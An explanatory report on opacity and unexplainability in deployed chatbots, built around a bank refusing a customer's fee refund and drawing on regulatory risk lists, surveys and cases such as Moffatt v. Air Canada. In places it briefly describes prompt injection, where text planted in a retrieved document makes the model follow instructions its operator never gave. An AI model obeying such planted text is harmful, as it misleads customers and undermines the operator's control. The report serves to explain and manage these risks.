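# Lack of transparency and explainability as a risk in deployed chatbots

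## What is hidden when a chatbot answers

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Banks, public bodies and technology companies use chatbots to answer questions about accounts, benefits or products. Most newer chatbots use a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A deployed chatbot, meaning one in real use, also includes the instructions, documents, tools and filters around the model. The provider is the organisation that builds the model or the system, and the deployer is the one that makes it available to users.

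Users of such a chatbot cannot find out why it gave a particular answer, and often the deployer cannot either. People who list AI risks call this a lack of transparency (too little information about the system reaches those who need it) or a lack of explainability (nobody can adequately explain a particular output to a human). They usually place it beside cybersecurity, bias (systematically different and unfair treatment of people or groups), and hallucination (a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact).

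### From scripts to language models

Older chatbots follow a script of rules that a programmer wrote in advance. Suppose a customer asks her bank's chatbot to refund a £12 late-payment fee on a credit card. If the message contains "refund" and "fee", the chatbot looks up the type of fee. If it is a late-payment fee, the chatbot checks whether she has already had a refund this year. If she has, it replies, "We cannot refund this fee." The rule may be bad, but anyone who has the list of rules can find it, show it to the customer and change it.

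Such a script is a decision tree, a chain of if-then-else rules. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper for financial regulators, classes decision trees among the models that humans can read directly. A large tree can still be too much for a reader to take in. The paper cites research suggesting that people can take in only about seven rules at once. But each reply uses only one path through the tree, and that path stays easy to follow.

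A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, not from a list of rules. The weights are numbers that the provider's software adjusted during training until the model predicted text well. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. No single weight holds the bank's refund policy, and a programmer who wanted to change the policy would not know which weights to edit.

### One answer, step by step

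Now suppose the bank replaces its script with a language model rented from a provider over the internet. The customer asks about her fee and again reads, "We cannot refund this fee."

Before the customer typed anything, the bank's software had prepared a system prompt for the model, a set of instructions that the operator writes and the user usually never sees. The bank might tell the model to be polite, discuss only the bank's own products, send complaints to a telephone line and never promise a refund. The model's provider may add its own instructions. The customer's message comes after these instructions: "Can I get the £12 late fee back? I was in hospital." The software normally sends the earlier turns of the conversation too, because the model keeps no memory between requests.

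In the next step, called retrieval, the system fetches documents and adds them to the model's input so that it can answer from them. A common method converts the question and every passage in the bank's files into lists of numbers, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The search might return the current card agreement, but it might also return last year's agreement or a page about overdrafts. The model receives any of these as ordinary text, in a single stream with the instructions and the question, with markers between the parts. This allows prompt injection, in which text from a user or a document makes the model follow instructions that its operator did not give.

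The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In each layer, it uses its weights to multiply and add these numbers, and it mixes information between tokens. It ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for more likely continuations. A model built like GPT-3 needs about 350 billion arithmetic operations for each token, or roughly two per weight. The operator can record all of them, but the record would be a list of multiplications and additions, and nobody could simply look up in it whether "I was in hospital" affected the answer.

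The scores do not yet settle the next word. The software converts them into probabilities and draws a token at random. In the usual formula, token *i* with score *s_i* has the probability

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *T*, the temperature, is a setting that many providers let the deployer change. Suppose the reply so far consists of the word "We", and only three continuations have scores high enough to matter: "cannot" with 4, "do" (as in "do not refund") with 2.5, and "can" with 1.5. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 77%, 17% and 6%, so roughly one customer in sixteen would get a reply that starts with "We can". At a temperature of 0.5 the chance of "can" drops to about 0.6%. The software adds the winning token to the text and the whole computation runs again for the next one.

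Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that, because tokens are drawn at random, the same input can produce different outputs and, in extreme cases, an unlikely draw can produce a hallucination. A likely draw can also produce a false answer. If nearly every card agreement in the training text ruled out refunds and this bank's agreement allows them, the false statement may well be the most likely one. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before the answer. They produce it by the same token-by-token process, and the provider may display it in full, in summary or not at all.

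Last, an output filter checks the draft. It can be a list of banned phrases or a second, smaller model that looks for problems such as financial promises the bank has not authorised. When a draft fails the check, the software can replace it with a stock sentence. The customer might read "We cannot refund this fee" even though the model had written that the bank would make an exception.

The customer, the bank and the provider each see a different part of this:

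| Step | Customer | Bank | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing | Everything it wrote, but perhaps not the provider's additions | The full text, within the limits of its contract and privacy rules |
| Customer's message | Everything | Everything, if it keeps logs | The full text, within the same limits |
| Retrieved documents | At most a citation or link | The passages, if it logs them | The passages, but not whether they are current |
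| Computation in the weights | Nothing | Nothing | Every number, but not what most of them mean |
| Random draw | Only the words that came out | The settings, and sometimes the probabilities of the leading candidates | The probabilities and the draws, if it records them |
| Output filter | Only the final text | Its own filter's log, and perhaps a notice from the provider's filter | Its own filter, but not the bank's |

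So the same five words could come from a line in the system prompt, an expired document, a pattern in the weights, random sampling or a filter, and the customer cannot tell which. The bank can reread its prompt, check which passages the search returned, look at the filter's log and send the same input fifty times to see how often the refusal comes back. But it has black-box access to the model, which means it can only send inputs and read outputs. The provider has white-box access and can inspect the weights and internal activity, but it does not know whether this bank makes exceptions for customers in hospital.

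Other arrangements change who can see what. A bank that downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own machines gains white-box access, and the model's provider sees none of the conversation. A bank that buys a finished chatbot from a software vendor, which rents the model from another company, may not know its own chatbot's system prompt.

### Three kinds of opacity

Opacity is a lack of transparency, explainability or both. In the refund case, it has three distinct causes, and fixing one may not affect the others.

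Some information is hidden because somebody withholds it. The bank could show the customer its system prompt but does not. The provider knows what text it trained the model on and may not tell the bank or the customer. There are good reasons to withhold some of this information. A published prompt can help an attacker, internal documents may contain personal data, and a training method may be a trade secret. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats the need to safeguard proprietary information as a factor to weigh when organisations plan transparency measures. Still, whoever holds the withheld information could release it, and a law or a contract could require them to.

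A deployer, such as a bank, can also lack information because it bought the model. Often the vendor withholds it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that vendors may be reluctant to explain how their models work or how they trained them, which makes independent checks difficult. Financial firms also generally lack both the money and the computing power to develop large language models themselves, so they never gain the knowledge that comes from building one. Even extensive vendor documents help only if the bank has staff who can judge them.

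The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports 118 firms' answers to a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Among firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, and 34% reported a complete understanding. The regulators attributed this largely to third-party models, which firms understood less well than models they had developed themselves. Third parties supplied a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The three largest model providers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022.

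The 46% figure is based on firms' self-assessments and covers all types of AI. Only 17% of the uses in 2024 involved foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. Gradient boosting, a technique that combines many small decision trees, accounted for 32%. The figure therefore shows that firms run systems they only partly understand, but it doesn't measure how well they understand their chatbots in particular.

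In October 2026 the two regulators published a new edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), with responses from 196 firms. By then generative AI, which produces text or images, made up 56% of the systems that firms reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of their third-party systems, against 77% for systems they had developed themselves. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. A bank may learn from these that the vendor tested the model and who pays if it fails, but it cannot learn why the chatbot refused a refund. Among respondents, 34% named limited transparency into third-party systems as a major constraint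 on adopting them.

The 46% and the 24% do not show a decline, because "partial understanding" of all AI and "deep knowledge" of bought AI are different measures. The regulators also warned that changes in respondents and scope limit comparisons between the editions. The newer figures do not separate chatbots from other AI. DIGIT reports that 16% of respondents used AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with some independence, for automated customer communications. Firms have become more dependent on outside suppliers for their most important systems, with third parties supplying 53% of those they rated as highly material in 2026, up from 35% in 2024.

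Even if a developer disclosed everything about a chatbot, nobody could yet read the computation that produces its answers. In a linear regression, a simple statistical model, each input has its own coefficient, so a lender can state how many points one missed payment takes off a credit score. In a deep neural network, the effect of one input depends on the others through many layers, so it has no fixed coefficient. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that even when anyone can download a model, it remains hard to assess how it will behave in future or to identify its capabilities and limits. Researchers can trace parts of the computation, but no method gives a complete account of how a large model arrives at an answer.

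### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

Writers on AI risk use three words for what is missing and disagree about their meanings, though least about transparency. NIST defines transparency by how much the people who interact with an AI system can learn about the system and its output, whether or not they know they are dealing with one. That information includes design decisions, training data, intended uses, and who decided to deploy the system and when. The right amount depends on who receives it. The customer needs to know that she is talking to a machine and where to complain, while a supervisor examining the bank may need the prompt, the logs and the test results.

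Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish the other two terms by the question each answers. Explainability is the extent to which a human can receive an explanation of a model's output. It answers a "why" question, such as why the chatbot refused the refund. Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings. It answers a "how" question, such as how the weights turned this input into the word "cannot". If people can interpret a model, they can also explain its outputs, but the reverse does not hold. For example, the bank might find that the refusal disappears whenever it deletes one line from the system prompt. It could then explain the refusal reasonably well without understanding anything that happened inside the model. Both properties come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on who is asking and what is at stake.

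A post hoc explanation is one produced after the answer, either with a separate method or by asking the model itself. Many of the separate methods use feature attribution, which assigns each part of the input a share of the responsibility for the output. In the 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey of financial firms, 81% of those using AI used some explainability method, most often a general ranking of input variables by importance. All post hoc explanations raise the problem of faithfulness, which is whether the explanation reports what caused the answer or merely sounds plausible. If the customer asks the chatbot why it refused, it may reply that her card agreement excludes late-payment fees, even if the search never fetched the agreement.

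NIST's framework, which it is now revising, reverses these definitions. There, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation ("how"), while interpretability concerns the meaning of an output in context ("why"). A vendor that promises the bank an "explainable" chatbot is therefore promising an account of the mechanisms under NIST's definition, but reasons for particular answers under the BIS paper's. A bank that has to answer a complaint needs the reasons. From here on, this report follows the BIS paper in using "explainability" for "why" and "interpretability" for "how".

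Anyone comparing studies has to check how each one uses the terms. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), for example, follows the NIST framework. It sorts 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven widely used chatbots, taken from the discussion site Reddit, into the framework's risk categories. Complaints that a chatbot was unreliable were the most frequent, and explainability was among the less frequent concerns. Reddit users are not a cross-section of bank customers, however, and a low count does not show that the problem is small, because users can often recognise a wrong answer but do not see the line in the system prompt that produced it.

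## Why risk lists name unexplainability beside bias, hallucination and security

Listing opacity beside bias, hallucination and cybersecurity comes mostly from finance, and most of the grouping is older than today's chatbots. In 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published an outlook on AI in business and finance. Daily Times reported in *OECD for addressing AI deployment challenges in financial sector* that the outlook warned of entrenched bias, financial decisions that nobody could explain, new forms of cyberattack and lost jobs. Hallucination joined the list when financial firms began to try out large language models.

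### Why finance counts it as a risk

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Shabsigh and Boukherouaa, 2023), by two staff members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), contains an early list of generative AI risks. The list includes bias, hallucination, explainability and cybersecurity, along with data privacy, synthetic data and financial stability.

Their case for including explainability starts from financial institutions' duty to explain their decisions to their own management and to outsiders, including supervisors. The duty covers how institutions market products, manage risks, fight money laundering and deal with customers. A bank that cannot explain why its chatbot refused a refund has therefore failed in this duty, even if the refusal was correct.

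Shabsigh and Boukherouaa argue that generative AI makes this duty harder to meet because nobody can reliably trace an output back to the data behind it. A credit-scoring model may learn from a few dozen known variables, but a language model learns from a large and varied body of text. Tracing is hardest for a hallucination, which may not correspond to any document. The computation in the model's weights also makes outputs harder to explain. Researchers had proposed techniques for explaining the results, but Shabsigh and Boukherouaa still found them unsatisfactory in 2023.

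Shabsigh and Boukherouaa suggest that, because a language model produces text rather than decisions, institutions can limit the damage by using it for advice and analysis and leaving the decision to a person who takes responsibility for it. This works for an analyst who checks a report the model has drafted, but it works badly for a customer chatbot, because no employee checks the reply before the customer reads it. A customer who reads "We cannot refund this fee" will probably take it as the bank's decision and give up. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa also warn that clients may not realise they are dealing with an automated system, and that using a chatbot does not release an institution from its legal obligations.

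The OECD's paper with the same main title, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2023), gave explainability even more prominence. In its chart of risks, lack of explainability is the only entry followed by three plus signs. The OECD uses this term for the difficulty of understanding both why and how a model produces its results, so it also covers interpretability.

Most of the OECD's reasons concern what people cannot do without an explanation. A trading firm whose model starts to lose money cannot tell which factors drove the losses, so it struggles to adjust its strategy. A lender finds it harder to notice that a model relies on unsuitable data. A rejected borrower can hardly identify or contest an unfair decision, and even after a fair one she does not learn what would improve her chances next time. Supervisors' rules assume that somebody can explain the model. The OECD expects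 these problems to lower trust in financial services that use AI.

The OECD also says that models become harder to interpret because they keep learning from the feedback they receive. This reason fits chatbots less well, because the weights of a typical deployed chatbot stay fixed while customers use it, though the provider may train a later version on their conversations.

### How health and general lists treat it

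The World Health Organization (WHO) leaves explainability out of two tables of risks in its *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024). The document covers large multi-modal models, which accept or produce images and other data as well as text. One table lists the potential risks of five uses, from diagnosis to drug research. Inaccurate or false output appears under all five, and bias under several. The other table, on risks to health systems as a whole, adds cybersecurity.

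Explainability appears elsewhere in the WHO guidance, in one of six ethical principles for AI in health, "Ensure transparency, 'explainability' and intelligibility". Under this principle, developers, medical staff, patients and regulators should all be able to understand the technology, each according to their capacity. The WHO also says these models may breach European data protection law, because companies cannot yet explain how they arrive at their outputs. But it counts false answers, bias and cyberattacks as risks, while it treats explainability as a standard that a system should meet.

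NIST does something similar across two documents. Its general framework of 2023 names seven traits of trustworthy AI. A system should give accurate and dependable results, avoid endangering people, resist attacks and recover from failures, protect privacy, and treat people fairly. People should also be able to explain and interpret it, and to get information about it and hold somebody accountable for it. Explainability therefore has the same rank as security and fairness. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists twelve risks:

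- information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- confabulation, which is NIST's word for hallucination
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying too heavily on a system
- information integrity, which the law firm DLA Piper (2024) summarises as false or misleading information spread at scale
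- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration

The profile's twelve risks do not include a lack of explainability. The last entry comes closest, because it includes components from outside suppliers that a firm cannot trace, which is a lack of transparency. The profile does recommend that organisations explain and document their models, but only to help manage the twelve risks.

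The omission is a little surprising, because NIST meant the profile to cover risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and both the IMF authors and the OECD say that generative AI makes explainability worse. NIST's choice makes more sense if a risk is something that can go wrong and explainability is a way to notice and correct it. But NIST does not apply that distinction strictly, since its list includes a poorly understood supply chain, which is also a condition that allows other things to go wrong.

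*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the broadest comparison of AI risk classifications. It sorts 1,612 risks from 65 published classifications into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Subdomain 7.4, "Lack of transparency or interpretability", covers difficulties in understanding or explaining how AI systems reach decisions. According to its definition, these difficulties lead people to mistrust the system, make it hard to enforce rules or hold anyone accountable for harm, and leave errors unidentified and uncorrected.

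A third of the 65 documents mention this subdomain, compared with 37% for false or misleading information, 37% for security vulnerabilities and 63% for unfair discrimination. The average document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, also a third, so it is about as common on these lists as a typical AI risk. It makes up only 3% of the individual entries, against 7% for security vulnerabilities, because documents that mention it give it about two entries each on average, against nearly five for security.

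The lists place the four problems as follows:

| List | Bias | False answers | Security | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shabsigh and Boukherouaa | Risk inherent in the technology | Part of robustness | Separate risk | Risk of performance, beside robustness |
| OECD | Separate risk | Part of robustness and reliability | Part of data-related risks | Separate risk |
| WHO | Risk | Risk | Risk to health systems | Ethical principle and legal problem |
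| NIST's general framework | Trait: fair | Trait: valid and reliable | Trait: secure and resilient | Trait: explainable and interpretable |
| NIST, generative AI profile | Risk | Risk | Risk | Not among the risks |
| Slattery and colleagues | Subdomain 1.1 | Subdomain 3.1 | Subdomain 2.2 | Subdomain 7.4 |

The finance lists probably differ from the WHO's because of the duty to explain. Where the law or a supervisor already requires a firm to give reasons, being unable to give them can itself cost the firm money, as a data breach can. Without such a requirement, opacity matters mainly because it makes bias, hallucination and security flaws harder to find and fix.

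### How much weight people give it

Regulators worry about opacity more than the firms they supervise do. For the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), researchers surveyed 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions: 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. Not everyone answered the question about risks. Among those who did, these shares named each of the four problems:

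| Risk | Regulators (127) | AI vendors (142) | Financial firms (342) | All (611) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and unreliable outputs | 70% | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| Adversarial and AI-driven cyber threats | 57% | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Bias and unfairness | 50% | 43% | 42% | 44% |
| Opacity and lack of explainability | 56% | 43% | 37% | 42% |

The three groups agree almost exactly about hallucination. For opacity, the Centre describes its figures as the shares of respondents who put it in their top five concerns. The regulators' share is 19 percentage points higher than the firms', the widest gap between those two groups on any risk in the survey. Opacity ranks fifth among the regulators' concerns and ninth among the firms'. A firm that left opacity out of its top five may still consider it a risk.

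The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that the gap exists because regulators need explanations to check whether a firm has followed the rules, while firms may not care much about tracing a model's logic as long as its outputs are accurate and reliable. The regulators' other answers fit this reading. Of 125 regulators, 33% called explainability and interpretability critical to their objectives, and another 46% called them important but not the only factor.

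Firms also do less than regulators want. Half of the financial firms used explainability methods, and the rest either did not or were unsure. This is well below the 81% that the Bank of England found in 2024, but that figure covers only UK firms that already used AI. Among the AI vendors, 52% rated their financial clients' expertise with such tools as low or nonexistent. Of the 130 regulators, 54 said they lacked standard measures of fairness, explainability or risk. All these answers concern AI in general, including credit models and fraud detection. At least 74% of the firms were piloting or running AI for customer support, but the survey does not show how much they worried about those systems.

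Chatbot users seldom complain about explainability. In their study of Reddit discussions about seven chatbots, Li and colleagues classed 1.23% of the reported risks as problems of explainability or interpretability. Problems of validity and reliability, such as false or inconsistent answers, averaged 61.3% across the chatbots.

The 1.23% understates how often users complain about opacity in the wider sense, because NIST's categories separate explainability from transparency. "Accountable and Transparent" averaged another 16.1%, but some of those complaints are about accountability, so the share for opacity as a whole is between about 1% and 17%.

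Even the 1.23% figure is imprecise. Li and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to sort the posts and comments, and it chose the right category for 87% of 200 examples that people had labelled by hand. A random sample of 200 would contain only two or three complaints about explainability, too few to show how well the model recognises them. If it wrongly moved even 1% of the other complaints into this category, the category would nearly double in size.

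Judging by the complaints themselves, there may be so few because users wanted to know how a chatbot had reached its answer mainly when the stakes were high and they had to verify it. Otherwise many preferred a short answer to a full account of the reasoning, and one user said they would rather not know what went on inside. A bank customer probably wants only a short answer when she asks about opening hours, but she is likely to want an explanation if the chatbot refuses her refund.

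Lack of transparency was among the five risks covered by the most documents when the MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to rate about 1,000 AI governance documents, most of them from the US federal government. The other four were security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, and loss of privacy. The researchers warn that the model tended to overstate coverage in documents that contained governance language. Since "transparency" is a common word in such documents, lack of transparency may be ranked too high.

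Lack of transparency is less prominent in reports of actual harm than in risk lists. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts reported incidents from 2015 to 2025 into the same subdomains. Domain 7 contains lack of transparency and five other subdomains, but the vast majority of its incidents fall under 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, so lack of transparency can account for only a small part of them.

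The low count of incidents doesn't settle whether opacity matters, because it has two possible explanations. Opacity may rarely hurt anyone, in which case legislators give it too much attention, or incident reports may not capture the harm it does. People report events, such as a chatbot inventing a policy or leaking personal data. If the operator took three months to find the cause because nobody could explain the chatbot's answers, the report will still describe an invented policy. And if customers never discover that a chatbot treated them unfairly, they won't report it.

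### Does opacity harm anyone by itself?

Critics of these lists can argue that an unexplained answer does no damage if it is right. A chatbot that correctly tells a customer her card agreement excludes refunds has informed her, even if nobody can explain how the model produced the answer. If the agreement does allow refunds, even a perfect explanation of the chatbot's error will not return her £12 unless somebody acts on it. On this view, the danger is wrong answers, and the way to deal with them is to test how often they occur.

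Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made an argument of this kind for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He begins with treatments that doctors use without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and researchers still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors were justified in using these drugs because experience and trials showed that they worked.

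London adds that explanations can mislead. Medicine has a long record of treatments that were based on plausible theories of disease but proved useless or harmful when tested. He concludes that when causes are this poorly understood, verified good results can matter more than an explanation of how a method produces them. If the most accurate systems are also the most opaque, requiring explanations could harm patients. He argues that developers should instead show that a system is accurate at a well-defined task, and that doctors should use it only for that task.

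This argument opposes requiring explainability but does not weaken the case for transparency. A hospital or bank can judge a test only if it knows what the testers measured, which cases they used, and whether the model had already seen those cases in training. The WHO points out that developers of large models have not disclosed their training data. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model passed a test because it can solve such problems or because it was trained on the same ones. London belonged to the expert group that contributed to the WHO guidance, which asks for both proof of performance and explainability.

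The comparison with drugs is also weaker for chatbots than for the diagnostic systems London had in mind. A lithium tablet keeps the same composition from year to year, and a trial tests it against a particular illness. A bank's chatbot accepts any question in any wording, and its answers can change when the bank edits the system prompt or the provider updates the model. The OECD cites a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which found that the behaviour of the same language model can change substantially in a fairly short time. A test therefore shows how one version of the chatbot handles questions like those in the test. It is good evidence for a narrow, repetitive task, such as giving a branch's opening hours, but much weaker evidence for advice about debt.

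A model can also pass its test for a bad reason. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a well-known case. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. A simpler model, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home.

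An ordinary accuracy test could not have caught this, because the test data came from the same hospitals and contained the same pattern. The researchers found it by reading the rules. They decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned other dangerous ones that nobody could read.

London could correctly reply that the researchers had tested whether the model predicted deaths under existing care, not whether it could decide whom to send home, and that a proper trial of the second task would have exposed the flaw. But the trial would have exposed it through patients who became sicker at home, while reading the rules harmed no one. An explanation is valuable here because it can reveal errors that a test has missed without putting patients at risk.

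Testing also measures average accuracy, which does not show whether a particular customer got a correct answer. Suppose the bank tries its chatbot on 1,000 old questions about fees and finds that it answers 990 correctly. If 50,000 customers a year ask such questions, about 500 of them will get a wrong answer. Better accuracy would reduce that number, but each customer who still got a wrong answer would need some way to discover the error and challenge it. In the Cambridge report, Eric Duflos of CGAP, an organisation that works on access to finance for poor people, observes that black-box models make it very difficult for consumers to challenge outcomes and for regulators to hold providers accountable.

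Tested performance may therefore well be enough when a chatbot's mistakes do little harm and anyone can check its answers. But when a wrong answer harms someone's finances or health and they cannot tell that it is wrong, high average accuracy does not replace a reason they can dispute.

### Could providers use models that people can read?

London accepts, at least for argument's sake, a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa also describe a general trade-off. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes it in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019).

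Rudin argues that for structured data with meaningful variables, such as age or number of previous loans, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system with a secret formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Rudin and her colleagues produced a model with three short rules, using only age, sex and number of previous offences, that was about as accurate on data from Florida. Caruana and colleagues had a similar result with pneumonia. Their newer model, which graphs each variable's effect, predicted deaths slightly better than a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

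Rudin also objects to explaining a black box after the fact. Many methods for doing this build a simple second model that imitates it. If the imitation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, its explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the people affected cannot tell which group they are in. She therefore proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs equally well.

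No interpretable model is available to replace the language model in a chatbot. Rudin's examples use a handful of variables to predict one number or category. A chatbot has to respond to free text on any subject with free text of its own, and no model that people can read does this nearly as well as the leading language models. People can read the rules of an old scripted chatbot, but it fails when a customer phrases a request in a way the programmer did not foresee. Since Rudin's proposal applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well, it does not rule out language models for conversation.

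A short set of rules could make many of the decisions that banks might leave to chatbots. Whether a customer gets a £12 fee refunded, for example, can depend on a few facts: the type of fee, the number of refunds she has had this year, and whether she was in hospital. A language model turns her message into the facts the rules need, the rules produce the decision, and the model puts it into a polite sentence. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa describe a related design, in which a language model interprets the question and a knowledge graph, a structured database of facts and the relations between them, supplies the answer. They note that joining the two smoothly is difficult and that researchers are still working on it.

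With this arrangement the bank can show the customer which facts it used and which rule it applied. The language model still extracts the facts and words the reply, and both steps remain partly opaque. It might overlook "I was in hospital" in her message, or make a partial refund sound like a refusal. These errors are easier to catch than a bad decision made inside the model, because the bank can compare the extracted facts with her message and the reply with the rule's output. But the method only covers questions the bank has foreseen. If she asks which account would suit her after a long illness, the bank has no rule to apply, and the answer comes from the language model alone.

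## How opacity makes the other three risks harder to find and fix

Suppose the bank's card agreement does allow refunds of late fees for customers who were in hospital. The chatbot's reply, "We cannot refund this fee", is then wrong, and the bank wants to know why. At least four causes could have produced the same five words:

| Cause | What happened | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model refuses more often when a name or dialect suggests a particular group | Ask the provider to retrain the model, switch to another, or take the decision away from the model |
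| Hallucination | The model stated a policy that appears in none of the bank's documents | Make sure the model receives the right passage, or let fixed rules decide |
| Security failure | Somebody planted text in a document that the search fetched, and the model followed it | Remove the document, find out how the text got in, and check which other customers it affected |
| Instruction | The bank's own system prompt tells the model never to promise a refund | Change the line, or keep it and pass these customers to an employee |

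In the last case nothing is wrong with the model, which did what the bank told it to do.

A bank that guesses the wrong cause may still believe it has solved the problem. Suppose it adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to refund late fees to customers who were in hospital. The customer asks again, gets her £12 and drops the one complaint that might have led the bank to the real cause. But if somebody planted text in a document, that text is still there and may distort next week's answers about overdrafts. If the model treats people with certain names worse, it will keep doing so wherever the new line doesn't apply.

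With its old script, the bank could have ruled out the customer's name as a cause by checking that no rule mentioned it, but now that it uses a language model, it has to look for separate evidence of each possible cause.

### Bias shows only across many conversations

Suppose the chatbot wrongly refuses 60% of eligible customers who write in standard English and 70% of those who write in a regional dialect. Out of 100 eligible dialect speakers, it refuses 70, and about 60 of them would have been refused even if they had written in standard English. The dialect therefore causes about 10 of the 70 refusals, but all 70 customers get the same message, so none of them can tell whether the dialect was the reason.

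She could rewrite her message in standard English and try again. If the chatbot now agrees to the refund, the dialect may have been the reason, or the software may have randomly picked a different word this time. She can't tell which from one pair of answers. By a standard statistical calculation, the bank would need about 360 conversations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, and no customer has access to that many.

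The bank's logs, if it keeps any, do not record which dialect each customer speaks. Many banks also have no data on their customers' ethnicity, and collecting it raises privacy problems. The model's provider may handle conversations from hundreds of deployers, but it does not know which of the bank's customers were entitled to a refund.

After the bank finds a gap, it still has to find the cause. The model may have learned from its training text to respond differently to dialect. The search could also be the cause. If it matches dialect phrases poorly to the formal wording of the card agreement, it will fetch the wrong page more often for these customers, and even an unbiased model would then give them worse answers. In that case, the bank would need to improve the search, because retraining the model would not help.

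Human clerks are opaque too. A clerk who refuses refunds to people with foreign names will rarely admit it and may not be aware of it, so an employer also needs statistics to discover it. A chatbot is easier to test, because the bank can send it the same message a thousand times and change only the name. Many tests for bias work this way. Bias in an opaque chatbot can therefore be detected, but somebody has to look for it, using data that the people it affects do not have.

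### A false answer looks like a true one

A hallucination is easier to recognise than bias because one reliable document can be enough to show that a statement is false. But the model produces false statements by the same process as true ones and in the same confident tone, so a customer has no reason to look for that document.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week, but the airline did not accept applications after travel. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, records that the reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel,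 which contradicted the chatbot.

In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. In its decision, the tribunal did not explain where the words came from and remarked that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot.

The case may not be an example of hallucination, though people often cite it as one. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many company chatbots still ran on scripts. An employee may have typed the wrong rule into a script or copied an old policy. In that case the airline could fix the problem by finding and correcting the sentence. If a language model had produced the sentence, correcting it would not stop the model from generating the same false promise in other words.

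The tribunal did not need to know which it was. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. So a customer can win compensation even if nobody explains the error.

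Moffatt, though, had the advantage of a screenshot of the reply and an airline that openly refused to honour it. Customers discover a false promise when they try to claim what the chatbot promised, but when it wrongly refuses them something, the error usually goes unnoticed because they pay.

Sometimes the operator has no document that could show whether a chatbot's answer is correct. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, it replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, describes the case in *AI hallucinations* (2025) and filed a complaint about it with the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025.

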